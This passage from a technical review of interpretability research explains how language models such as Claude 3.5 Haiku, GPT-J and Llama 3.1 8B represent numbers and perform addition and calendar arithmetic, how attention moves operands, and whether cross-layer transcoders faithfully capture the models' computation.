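When Zhou and colleagues removed long waves from the MLP outputs, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still predicted the last digit accurately. When they removed short waves from the attention outputs, its errors were smaller than 6. Similarly, suppressing the last-digit path in Haiku changed only the last digit. Zhou and colleagues used no transcoder, so the separation of size and last digit is unlikely to be an artifact of cross-layer transcoders.

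They also conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the answer's size while attention mainly handles the remainders. This conclusion is less certain because Kantamneni and Tegmark found late attention heads in GPT-J that take the answer from earlier MLPs and pass it to the output. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, filtering attention would remove remainders that the MLPs had computed.

The short waves seem to come from training on ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues found none when they trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights. That model reached 94.44% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small, trained the same way, reached only 53.95%. When they gave it number embeddings from a pre-trained model and kept those fixed during training, it reached 100% in all five runs.

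The researchers suspect that closed models use waves too, because all the wrong answers they observed from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 87% of those from PaLM-2, were off by a multiple of ten. But a model with a lookup table for the last digit and a poor estimate of the answer's size would make the same kind of error.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a formula for how a model represents a number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. If *h*(*a*) is the residual stream at the token for *a*, the formula is

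*h*(*a*) = *C* · *B*(*a*),

*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

*B*(*a*) contains nine values: the number *a*, and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. The researchers used linear regression to fit the matrix *C*, which maps these values into the residual stream. A line combined with one circle gives a helix, whose height represents the size of the number. Here, four circles share one line. The numbers 36, 46 and 56 have the same position on the circle with period 10, but different positions on the line and on the circle with period 100.

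The researchers chose the periods partly by judgement. A Fourier transform of GPT-J's representations showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, but the peak at 2 was absent when they used 361 numbers instead of 360. They included a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

To test the formula, they patched it into the model. For example, they might run GPT-J on 33+59, replace the residual stream at the token 33 with the fitted helix for 36, and measure how much the logit of 95 rises. The table gives the average rise over 100 pairs of sums, at the layer where each replacement worked best.

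| Replacement | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix (line and four circles) | 7.21 |
| Four circles only | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix achieves 86% of the effect of the real activation and beats the principal components, the nine directions in which the activations vary most. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. The helix does worse than the principal components when the task is to divide by 5 and discard the remainder, multiply by 1.5, or solve *x* − *a* = 0. GPT-J's representation of numbers therefore probably has some structure that the helix leaves out.

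In GPT-J, the residual stream at the last position fits a helix for *a*+*b*. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how the model builds and uses this helix. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the operands to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits.

They also tested individual neurons and found that GPT-J could still complete 80% of the prompts with about 1% of the neurons intact and the rest mean-ablated. They then modelled the input to each remaining neuron with linear and periodic functions of *a*, *b* and *a*+*b*. Replacing the real inputs with the modelled ones preserved roughly 75% of the performance.

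Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles. The evidence is strong for the representations at the start and end of the calculation, but not for the step between them. They say they do not know the exact mechanism and could not isolate the trigonometric products in the model. A lookup table could map the digits 6 and 9 on two circles to the position of 5 on a third, and the result would still fit a helix for *a*+*b*.

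The fit at the last position was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. The researchers suspect that Llama uses additional algorithms, perhaps because its MLPs are gated.

Representing numbers on circles protects against noise. A straight line fits GPT-J's representations of numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). Yet when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers along that line and took the nearest number as the answer, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. Neighbouring numbers are too close together on the line to tell apart reliably, whereas on a circle with period 10 they are 36 degrees apart.

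### Months, weekdays and hours

Calendar questions are a natural way to look for modular arithmetic in a language model, because weekdays repeat every seven days and months every twelve. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral and Llama models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The days or months formed a circle when the models' activations at the day or month token were plotted along the two directions in which they varied most.

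A circular representation doesn't prove that the model calculates with it. GPT-2 has such representations but does no better than a trivial baseline on these questions. Mistral and Llama can answer the questions, but they reach only trivial accuracy when the same problems are written as plain modular addition.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on such questions. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours on a 24-hour clock. Like the models that Engels and colleagues studied, it could not do the equivalent modular arithmetic when asked explicitly.

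The researchers used training to search for small subspaces of the residual stream that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. They tested a subspace by copying its contents from one prompt into another. If it carries the starting month, copying from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December, which is two months after October.

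These swaps showed that the model combines the starting point and the offset in layer 18, at the last position. Just before that layer's MLP, swapping either one changed the answer as expected more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the result worked almost every time. Plain sums followed a similar pattern. But the circle of months or weekdays did not reliably appear at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

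So the model combines the inputs before the calendar circle appears. To find out what it computes at that point, Feucht and colleagues copied results between sums and calendar questions. When they copied the result of 6+8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the 14th month counting from January. The copied result produced the expected month about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly.

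Copying results in the other direction, from month questions into plain sums, is more revealing. Six months after August is February, but with that result copied in, the model tended to answer 14, not 2. Two questions that both lead to September could give 9 or 21, depending on the sum before reduction. The model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting some answers that were 100 too high, such as 114, and it never answered with a month.

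Llama therefore adds first, then reduces the sum to the calendar cycle. It often gets the addition right even when its final answer is wrong. For questions the model had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", copying the result into a sum still gave the correct total (here 30) in 63% of interventions. Feucht and colleagues did not study how later layers turn 14 into February.

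Llama's procedure differs from that of small networks trained only on modular addition, which use waves that fit the modulus. Llama's waves have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 whether the question is about numbers, months or hours. The researchers found these waves on plain sums and then used them to change the model's answers to calendar questions. To do so, they had to make the waves ten times their usual strength, so the result shows that the waves can influence the answer but not how much they normally contribute.

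Much of the computation in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums with two large operands. Llama uses the same small group for months, weekdays and hours, much as Haiku uses its 6+9 feature for both written sums and the years of journal volumes.

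### One sum in three descriptions

The three accounts of addition look more similar when applied to the same problem, 36+59. The middle row has examples of the kinds of rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe.

| Account | Last digit | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku's transcoder features | 6+9 feeds "sum ends in 5" | "Near 36 plus near 60" feeds "sum near 92" |
| Bag of heuristics | Rules such as "the first operand is even" | Rules such as "the result is between 90 and 100" |
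| Helix | Period 10: 216° + 324° = 540°, the same as 180° | Period 100: 129.6° + 212.4° = 342° |

The number 5 is at 180 degrees on the circle with period 10, and 95 is at 342 degrees on the circle with period 100. In all three accounts, only one answer fits both the signals about the remainder and those about the size.

A single lookup-table feature can also be built from waves. Suppose the feature reads three waves of amplitude 1 from the first operand, with periods 10, 5 and 2, and all three peak when the number ends in 6. Their sum is then 3, compared with at most 0.5 for any other last digit. The feature reads three more waves from the second operand, which all peak when it ends in 9.

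For 36+59, the feature receives 3 + 3 = 6. If only one digit matches, it receives at most 3.5. With a threshold of 4, it fires only when the first operand ends in 6 and the second ends in 9. Its operand plot is therefore a grid of separate points. Each wave depends on only one operand, so the feature satisfies the parallelogram constraint and doesn't need an earlier step to combine the operands.

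With fewer waves or a lower threshold, the feature would respond to a wider set of digits and look more like the wave-based neurons in small networks. A feature can therefore be anywhere on a range from lookup table to wave.

Ameisen and colleagues also consider the accounts compatible. Some of Haiku's important features have operand plots similar to those of the GPT-J neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe with waves. Ameisen and colleagues see their own high- and low-precision features as essentially versions of the same method, in which separate calculations support the same final answer. They start from the steps of the calculation, while Kantamneni and Tegmark start from the representation of numbers.

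Circles could also explain the roughly periodic features that Ameisen and colleagues suspect are artefacts. If the model represents numbers as points on circles, a transcoder limited to sparse features may produce periodic features that play no separate role in the model.

Waves also fail to describe some of Haiku's features, such as those for numbers that start with 9 or 95. The numbers that start with 9 (9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999) don't repeat at a fixed interval, because they are grouped by how they are written. Ameisen and colleagues note that such features are consistent with some error in the helix approximation. Similar features could account for some of the 14% of the patching effect that the helix missed, although that measurement comes from GPT-J and the features come from Haiku.

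### A continuous count divided into features

A different task, line breaking, shows more clearly how discrete features can describe a continuous quantity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives tokens of varying lengths rather than characters.

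Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku represents this count along a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. Sparse features divide the curve into sections. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose one feature is most active at 30 characters and the next at 40. At 34 characters, their activities might be 0.6 and 0.4, and together they write

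0.6 × *d*₃₀ + 0.4 × *d*₄₀,

where *d*₃₀ and *d*₄₀ are their decoder vectors. This point lies on the straight line between the two vectors. As the count rises, activity passes from one feature to the next, and the point moves along a chain of short lines that approximates the curve. A dictionary with more features could use more and shorter lines. The number of features would then depend on the dictionary, not on how the model counts.

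The same could be true of Haiku's approximate addition features, such as "near 57" and "sum near 92". They overlap and cover ranges of different widths, as one would expect if a transcoder had divided up a continuous representation of size. If so, researchers who counted Haiku's size features would learn more about the transcoder than about Haiku.

The description also affects how complicated the calculation looks. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the model adds up token lengths to get the character count, and attention heads then "twist" the curve. In geometric terms, the twist is one operation on the whole curve, but a graph of features would show it as many separate connections, each for a different section.

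Last digits are a harder case than character counts because there are only ten of them. Ten features can represent ten points on a circle exactly, so the features can't show whether the model encodes the digits as points on a circle or as ten separate categories.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* used sparse autoencoders to look for similar features in open models. It found features whose activity rises and then falls as the position in the line increases. Automatic labels often missed these features' role in counting, much as one missed the role of the Llama neuron for answers ending in 7.

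### Telling a lookup table from a rotation

Lookup-table features can read from circles and write to them, so finding a circle for the operands or the answer doesn't show which method a model uses. Moving an operand around its circle by a whole digit wouldn't show this either. Changing 36 to 37 on the circle with period 10 would switch off the 6+9 feature and switch on the 7+9 one, and both accounts predict that the answer's last digit changes from 5 to 6.

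Moving the operand by half a digit would be a better test. If the model adds by rotation, the answer should land halfway between 5 and 6 on the circle, with its signal as strong as before. If the model uses a table of sharply tuned features, the signal should weaken because the operand matches no entry well. A table of broadly tuned features could still behave much like a rotation.

Ablation could also distinguish a lookup table from waves. Removing one table entry should cause errors only on certain sums, such as those of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and should not affect 37+58, while removing a wave should affect sums of every kind. The test needs to target neurons, because the transcoder's 6+9 feature is already inactive on 37+58, so suppressing it there would change nothing. A researcher could ablate the neurons that contribute most to the 6+9 feature, run all 10,000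 sums, and check whether the errors form a grid of points.

Feucht and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the 28 neurons in layer 18 depend on whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers set both to zero, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, which is the expected effect of removing a wave with period 2.

Individual neurons in the same layer can still look like entries in a table. A neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two values, and in about 17 of the 28 neurons, each value responds to a different input on calendar questions. For example, one neuron's first value is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second is active when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product is large only when both conditions hold, so the neuron covers one combination in a five-by-five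 table of remainders.

Each neuron with period 5 also writes a vector in the plane of the circle with that period. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum of these vectors points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Groups of neurons with periods 2, 10 and 20 do the same on their own circles. Together, the neurons in a group produce the angle that a rotation would give, although each one responds to particular combinations of inputs.

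The evidence for this combination of table and rotation is clearest on calendar questions. On plain sums, both readings in all 28 neurons respond to both operands, so it is harder to see which combination each neuron covers. Haiku's neurons are not gated, so researchers can't assume that it works this way.

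## What the graphs miss by freezing attention

Attention has to bring both operands to the same position before a model can add them, whether it uses a lookup table or rotation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for `calc: 36+59=` shows that both reach the = position, but not why the attention heads took information from 36 and 59 rather than from "calc" or the plus sign.

### The two halves of an attention head

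The output-value part of a head, the product *W*ₒ*W*ᵥ, determines what the head moves. The query-key part determines how much it takes from each position. It computes a query from the residual stream *x*ᵢ at the receiving position and a key from the residual stream *x*ⱼ at an earlier one. Apart from a constant factor, the attention score is the dot product of the two:

*S*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ · *Wx*ⱼ,

where *W* combines the head's query and key matrices. The softmax function then turns the scores into the attention pattern:

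*A*ᵢⱼ = exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*S*ᵢₖ).

An attribution graph includes the output-value part, because every edge between two positions runs through it. The weight *A*ᵢⱼ enters the edge as a fixed number, so if a feature at = for "a sum needs its answer" made a head attend to 36, the graph would have no edge for that effect. An edge also adds up the contributions of all the heads involved, so it doesn't show which head produced the effect.

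In Ameisen and colleagues' acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer DAG. They suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends, an effect that a graph with frozen attention doesn't show. Hanna and Ameisen also froze the attention patterns in their 2026 graphs, so those graphs have the same gap.

### A multiple-choice question

The gap matters most when the model's main step is choosing where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered B. In the graph, the answer comes from features for tokens that follow "(B)", from the token B itself, and from "say B" features. The graph shows that Haiku answered B because it took information from option B, but not how it chose that option over the other two.

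Three "correct answer" features fire on the right option, and interventions showed that they play a crucial role. The researchers could only guess how, because the features act through the attention pattern, which the graphs freeze.

Freezing attention seems to hide less in a plain sum, which contains only two numbers to choose from. But Haiku also uses its 6+9 feature to predict the year of a citation from the journal *Polymer*. For that it needs the volume number, 36, rather than the page number, 837, and the graph doesn't show how it chooses between them.

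### How the operands reach the last position

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan studied how attention moves operand information between tokens before attribution graphs existed, in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023). They ran GPT-J on pairs of questions that differed only in their operands. They then copied the output of one attention or MLP layer at one token from the first run into the second, and measured how far the probabilities moved towards the first question's answer. At the last token, the largest effects came from attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20.

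The attention layers and the MLPs could each have been carrying the operands or the result. To distinguish operands from results, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the swaps with questions that have the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. The later MLPs at the last token then accounted for only 4.4% of the total MLP effect, down from 40.2%, while attention mattered in much the same layers as before. This is good evidence that attention brings the operands to the last token and the MLPs then produce the result. They swapped the output of whole attention layers, so they could not tell which heads were responsible.

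Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how little information a model can move between tokens and still do arithmetic. They worked mainly on Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, and on sums of three numbers from 0 to 100. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's residual stream with an average over many prompts that had the same token in the same place but different numbers elsewhere. A token 36 therefore still carried the information that it was 36 and part of a sum, but no information about the other operands. In the next two layers (15 and 16, counting from zero), only the last token could attend to the others. After that, each token could attend only to itself and the marker that opens the text.

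The restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right. Performance collapsed when the researchers held the tokens back for one more layer. In the full model, blocking only the last token's attention to the other tokens in layer 15 sharply reduced accuracy on every task.

Layers 15 and 16 together have 64 attention heads. Mamidanna and colleagues removed them one at a time, starting with the least important, and the restricted model was still 95.5% accurate with five left. Three of those five each attend to a different operand. This is consistent with the work of Nikankin and colleagues, who found a few copying heads in the same model.

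The result is also relevant to the argument that lookup-table features are necessary, because that argument assumes no earlier step has combined the operands. In Llama 3 8B, the second operand's token doesn't need information about the first operand. The unrestricted model may still combine them early, and the evidence is weaker for two-number sums, where the restricted model kept 85.4% of the correct answers. The restricted versions of Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J kept only 62.0% and 64.7%, even with seven and eight layers of transport.

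The wording of the prompt made a much larger difference. The full Llama 3 8B gets at least 96% of the sums right in each of these forms:

| Form of the addition problem | Right answers the restricted model keeps |
|---|---|
| A+B= | 85.4% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% |
| "If you add A to B, you will get" | 99.5% |
| A story about two people's cookies | 0.5% |
| Python code that prints a+b | 0.1% |

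Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that arithmetic in stories and code needs further components. The model may first have to copy the number to another token, such as from the 36 in "a = 36" to the later "a" in the print statement. The averaging would erase that step. If so, the short route from operand to last token describes only prompts in which the operands appear directly in the expression.

These experiments show when the operands move and through which heads, but not what makes a head attend to an operand.

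### Splitting the attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address that question with a method called query-key attribution. The attention score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the residual stream at each of the two positions if the other stays fixed. Suppose a sparse autoencoder writes the two residual streams as

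*x*ᵢ = Σₘ *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + *β* + *ε*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ = Σₙ *g*ₙ*d*ₙ + *β* + *ε*ⱼ,

where *f* and *g* are the activities of features at the two positions, *d* their decoder vectors, *β* a constant and *ε* the reconstruction errors. Multiplying out gives

*S*ᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ *f*ₘ*g*ₙ (*d*ₘ · *Wd*ₙ)
 + Σₘ *f*ₘ (*d*ₘ · *W*(*β* + *ε*ⱼ))
 + Σₙ *g*ₙ ((*β* + *ε*ᵢ) · *Wd*ₙ)
 + (*β* + *ε*ᵢ) · *W*(*β* + *ε*ⱼ).

Each term in the top line belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. In an invented example, a "sum needs its answer" feature has an activity of 2 at = and an "operand" feature has an activity of 3 at 36. If *d*ₘ · *Wd*ₙ is 0.4 for this pair, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.4 = 2.4 to the score.

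The number of feature pairs grows quadratically with the number of active features at each position. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and examine the largest.

The method explains the score but not the attention weight, which also depends on the scores at other positions. If 36 scores 2.4 and three other positions score 0, the head gives 36 a weight of 79%. If one of those three, 59, also scores 2.4, each operand gets 46%, even though the score for 36 hasn't changed. The researchers can inspect the scores at the other positions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

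Joining this to an attribution graph requires knowing which heads carry each edge. Two transcoder features several layers apart can interact through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the cross-layer transcoders in these graphs with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. They drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each edge passes through at most one head at a time. With this method, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an edge may hold only for the prompt at hand.

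### What the pairs show

The one arithmetic case is checking a sum. When prompted for a yes or no answer to "18+5=23?", Haiku outputs yes, and it outputs no if the 5 is changed to 6. Kamath and colleagues found two sets of heads, which they call concordance heads and discordance heads, that attend from the 23 back to the second operand. They found no clear sign that Haiku uses the obvious method of adding the numbers and comparing the result with 23.

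At the 23 token, features for "numbers separated by an interval of 5" are active. When the operand has a "5" feature, they raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads. When it has a "6" feature, they do the opposite. The model seems to compute that 18 to 23 is a step of 5 and compare that step with the operand. An attribution graph with frozen attention would not show this comparison, because it happens in the attention score.

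The causal evidence comes from a different question, whether a banana is yellow, where the same heads play similar roles. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side changed Haiku's answer from yes to no. The researchers report no such test on the sum. None of their examples covers how the = selects its operands in `36+59=`, the central sum in the circuit-tracing work, so that step remains unexplained.

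For the World War II question, query-key attribution confirmed much of the earlier guess. The heads that carry the answer attend to "correct answer" features. Part of the attention score comes from the constant *β* on the query side, which gives these heads a general tendency to attend to correct answers. Features for multiple-choice questions strengthen this tendency. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on B and added them to A or C, the model's answer changed. They could not fully trace how Haiku recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

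Another of their experiments suggests that the interventions on 36+59 might have had smaller effects on the answer if attention had not been frozen. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with Sally. To stop this, the researchers had to change the attention scores of roughly 3% to 10% of the heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when an earlier one stops attending. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention when they suppressed features in the sum, which would have prevented any such compensation.

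### Sparse replacements for attention layers

Query-key attribution treats each attention head as a unit, but a head may do several unrelated jobs, and several heads may share a single job. A natural remedy is to replace attention with more interpretable components, as transcoders do for MLPs. Kamath and colleagues tried this with the multi-token transcoder, but its errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

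He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, had more success with a design called Lorsa. It replaces the 32 heads in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B with about 32,000 small ones, of which only the 128 most active at each token contribute to the output. Each small head reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to one direction, so it moves a single number. Like a transcoder, Lorsa is trained to match the original layer's output as closely as possible. Groups of 128 small heads share their query and key weights, because separate weights for each head would take far too many parameters.

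He and colleagues did try Lorsa on arithmetic. For `36+62=`, three small heads bring each operand to the last position. Those for the 36 respond to

- a first operand from 27 to 43,
- a first operand ending in 4, 5 or 6, and
- a first operand ending in 6, 7 or 8.

Only 36 meets all three conditions. The split into rough size and last digit resembles the one in Haiku's graph, although it comes from a different model and a different kind of layer. It suggests that the separation is already there when the operands arrive, before any lookup feature fires. These heads show what information the model moves, but their query-key half would still need a separate explanation.

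The same group at Fudan University has since combined Lorsa with transcoders into what it calls complete replacement models. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, these models supply the attention nodes in the site's graphs for Qwen3 1.7B. Neuronpedia's announcement uses the Dallas prompt as its example rather than a sum.

Another option is to change the model itself, as Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They gave every attention connection a gate that is either open or closed, and trained the model to keep as few gates open as it could without losing accuracy. They illustrate the effect with two small four-layer transformers trained on two-digit addition, both of which get the sums right. The ordinary one spreads its attention over all the tokens, while the sparse one attends in its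 first layer to the digits it has to add, and in its second layer to a carry only when there is one.

Further training of this kind left GPT-2 with 0.22% of its attention connections and almost the same loss. Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions and compared ten attribution graphs, none for an addition prompt. Explaining 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the sparse version, and analysing a graph took minutes instead of hours. But the sparse version's graphs describe the retrained model, not the original GPT-2. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the retrained model routes most of the relevant information through five heads, while the original uses more than forty.

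## Whether the transcoder computes the way the model does

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a separate network trained only to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model it describes. Two networks can produce the same outputs by different steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares them to sorting algorithms, which all put a list in the same order but use different steps to do it.

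Researchers can also misidentify how a network computes without using a transcoder. McCracken and colleagues recount that one team explained both networks trained on modular addition and networks trained to combine permutations (reorderings of a list) with a single scheme. Others then examined permutation networks trained under identical conditions and concluded that these used a different method. Both methods give correct answers, so the networks' answers couldn't show which one they used.

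A transcoder has less freedom than this, because it must match the output of every layer. Olah points out that if two sorting programs had to hold the same list in memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same program. Ameisen and colleagues hope that this requirement, together with a broad range of training text, keeps their CLTs close to the model's real computation, but neither guarantees it. A CLT with no error on its training text could still compute a different function on other inputs. A CLT also has more freedom than a per-layer transcoder, because it can match the output of layer 20 using features at layer 3.

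### Anthropic's measurements

Ameisen and colleagues first tested whether a graph predicts what happens when they switch off, or ablate, a feature. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph, recorded how much the activity of later features changed, and compared these changes with the influence the graph assigns to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.72. Few pairs had a strong influence in the graph and no effect in the experiment, or the reverse. A feature's influence on the answer also predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edge to the answer or its activity did.

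That is a good result, but part of the agreement is automatic because the researchers held the MLP outputs fixed in the feature's own layer and the next two. Agreement is also partly automatic in the other tests with frozen attention. The researchers also compared absolute values, so a feature that suppresses another counts as a match even if the graph shows it promoting the other.

A second experiment compared the whole local replacement model with the original model. The researchers made the same small change to both, again with attention frozen, and measured how the residual stream changed at each later layer. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With the largest CLT for 18L, Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the similarity one layer later ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on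 the layer and the type of change.

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. At a cosine of 0.8, even a prediction of the best possible length has a squared error equal to 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared length of the real change. If the researchers normalised the error by that squared length, most of the 0.4 error comes from the wrong direction rather than the wrong size.

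As errors build up further on, the predicted change gradually becomes less accurate in direction, and its size can become completely wrong. Both problems were somewhat worse for larger CLTs, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately. Lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a CLT follows the model's steps more faithfully.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalisation explains much of the error in size. The original model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream, whereas the local replacement model keeps using the number from the unchanged run. If a change doubles the length of the stream, the next layer receives a vector of the usual length in the original model but one twice as long in the replacement. Reconstruction errors are another likely cause, because the replacement adds them back as fixed vectors, while the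 parts of the original model they stand for can respond to the change.

The researchers acknowledge that these results seem at odds with the many interventions that worked, but those interventions were easier tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole supernode and checked only whether later supernodes and the output moved in the expected direction. The tests on 36+59, which were of this kind, support the separation between the last-digit path and the size path, but they don't show that the graph could predict the effect of changing any one feature by a given amount. Ameisen and colleagues report that predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers after it.

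Per-layer transcoders did not solve the problem. Their cosine similarities were about the same as CLTs'. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest per-layer transcoders it then grew slightly faster than in CLTs, perhaps because a CLT's features can skip layers, so their effects pass through fewer steps.

### One feature in place of two steps

Skipping layers may lead a CLT to omit intermediate steps that the model computes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) argues that the sparsity penalty rewards these omissions. It is a post on the forum LessWrong that resulted from a one-week research sprint.

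A hypothetical example shows how the penalty does this. Suppose the MLP in layer 5 of a model combines a 6 and a 9 and writes a "6+9" signal, and the MLP in layer 8 reads that signal and writes "ends in 5". Each signal is a vector of length 1.

A CLT can follow these steps with two features. A "6+9" feature at layer 5 writes the first signal, and a "sum ends in 5" feature at layer 8 reads it and writes the second. But the "6+9" feature can also write to layer 8, so it can produce both signals without the other feature. If each active feature has an activity of 1 and the constants λ and *c* are both 1, the penalties are:

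| Solution | Active features | Length of each feature's joined decoder vectors | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the steps | 2 | 1 and 1 | tanh(1) + tanh(1) = 1.52 |
| Shortcut | 1 | √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 | tanh(1.41) = 0.89 |

Both solutions reproduce both MLP outputs exactly, so training favors the shortcut. The shortcut also works for other pairs of digits if the CLT gives a second decoder vector to the 7+8 feature and every other lookup-table feature whose digits have a sum ending in 5. The attribution graph would then contain no "sum ends in 5" feature and would not show that layer 8 depends on the signal from layer 5.

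The penalty is lower because it uses the length of the concatenated decoder vectors, so *N* vectors of equal length count as √*N* times the length of one, rather than *N* times. Lange and colleagues add that wide, shallow networks can often approximate deep ones, and a CLT's early features amount to a very wide, shallow network.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's CLT evidently did not take this shortcut everywhere, because its graph for 36+59 contains a "sum ends in 5" feature that receives input from the 6+9 features. But the 6+9 features also directly promote numbers ending in 5. These direct effects could reflect how Haiku works, or the CLT could be partly taking the shortcut.

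In the invented example, switching off the "6+9" feature wouldn't reveal a shortcut, because this should remove "ends in 5" under either solution, as it does in the original model. A better test is to remove the "6+9" signal after layer 5 has written it, while leaving layer 5's input unchanged. Under the shortcut solution, "ends in 5" should survive because the feature that writes it is still active, whereas in the original model it disappears because layer 8 can no longer read the "6+9" signal. Lange and colleagues recommend breaking the connection between two layers in this way to distinguish real multi-step circuits from a single signal that several layers reinforce.

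### The experiment with a known circuit

To see whether training really produces shortcuts, Lange and colleagues built a two-layer network by hand. It computes

(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*),

where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which an XOR can be true. For example, ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1) is 1 if *a* is true and *b* is false, and 0 otherwise. One neuron in the second layer adds up these four values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if both XORs are true.

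A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs, with enough pressure towards sparsity, reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. It replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table made of eight first-layer features. Four of them each matched one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the intermediate and final results at the same time. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false.

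Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but the second layer's transcoder read the intermediate results, as the real neuron does. It had to, because a per-layer transcoder for the first layer can't write to the second.

This shows that a CLT can misrepresent the steps of a computation while having no reconstruction error, but not how often that happens in a language model. With only 16 inputs, a lookup table is small, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that tables may not be feasible for more complicated inputs. Two-digit addition is an intermediate case, since a table of last digits needs only 100 entries.

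### Signs of shortcuts in language models

A CLT that takes shortcuts should use more features in early layers, where a feature can write to the most layers. In Lange and colleagues' CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. Zhuo and colleagues report a similar pattern for Qwen3-8B-Base and cite the same explanation. With a shared budget averaging ten features per layer, layer 3 received 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest.

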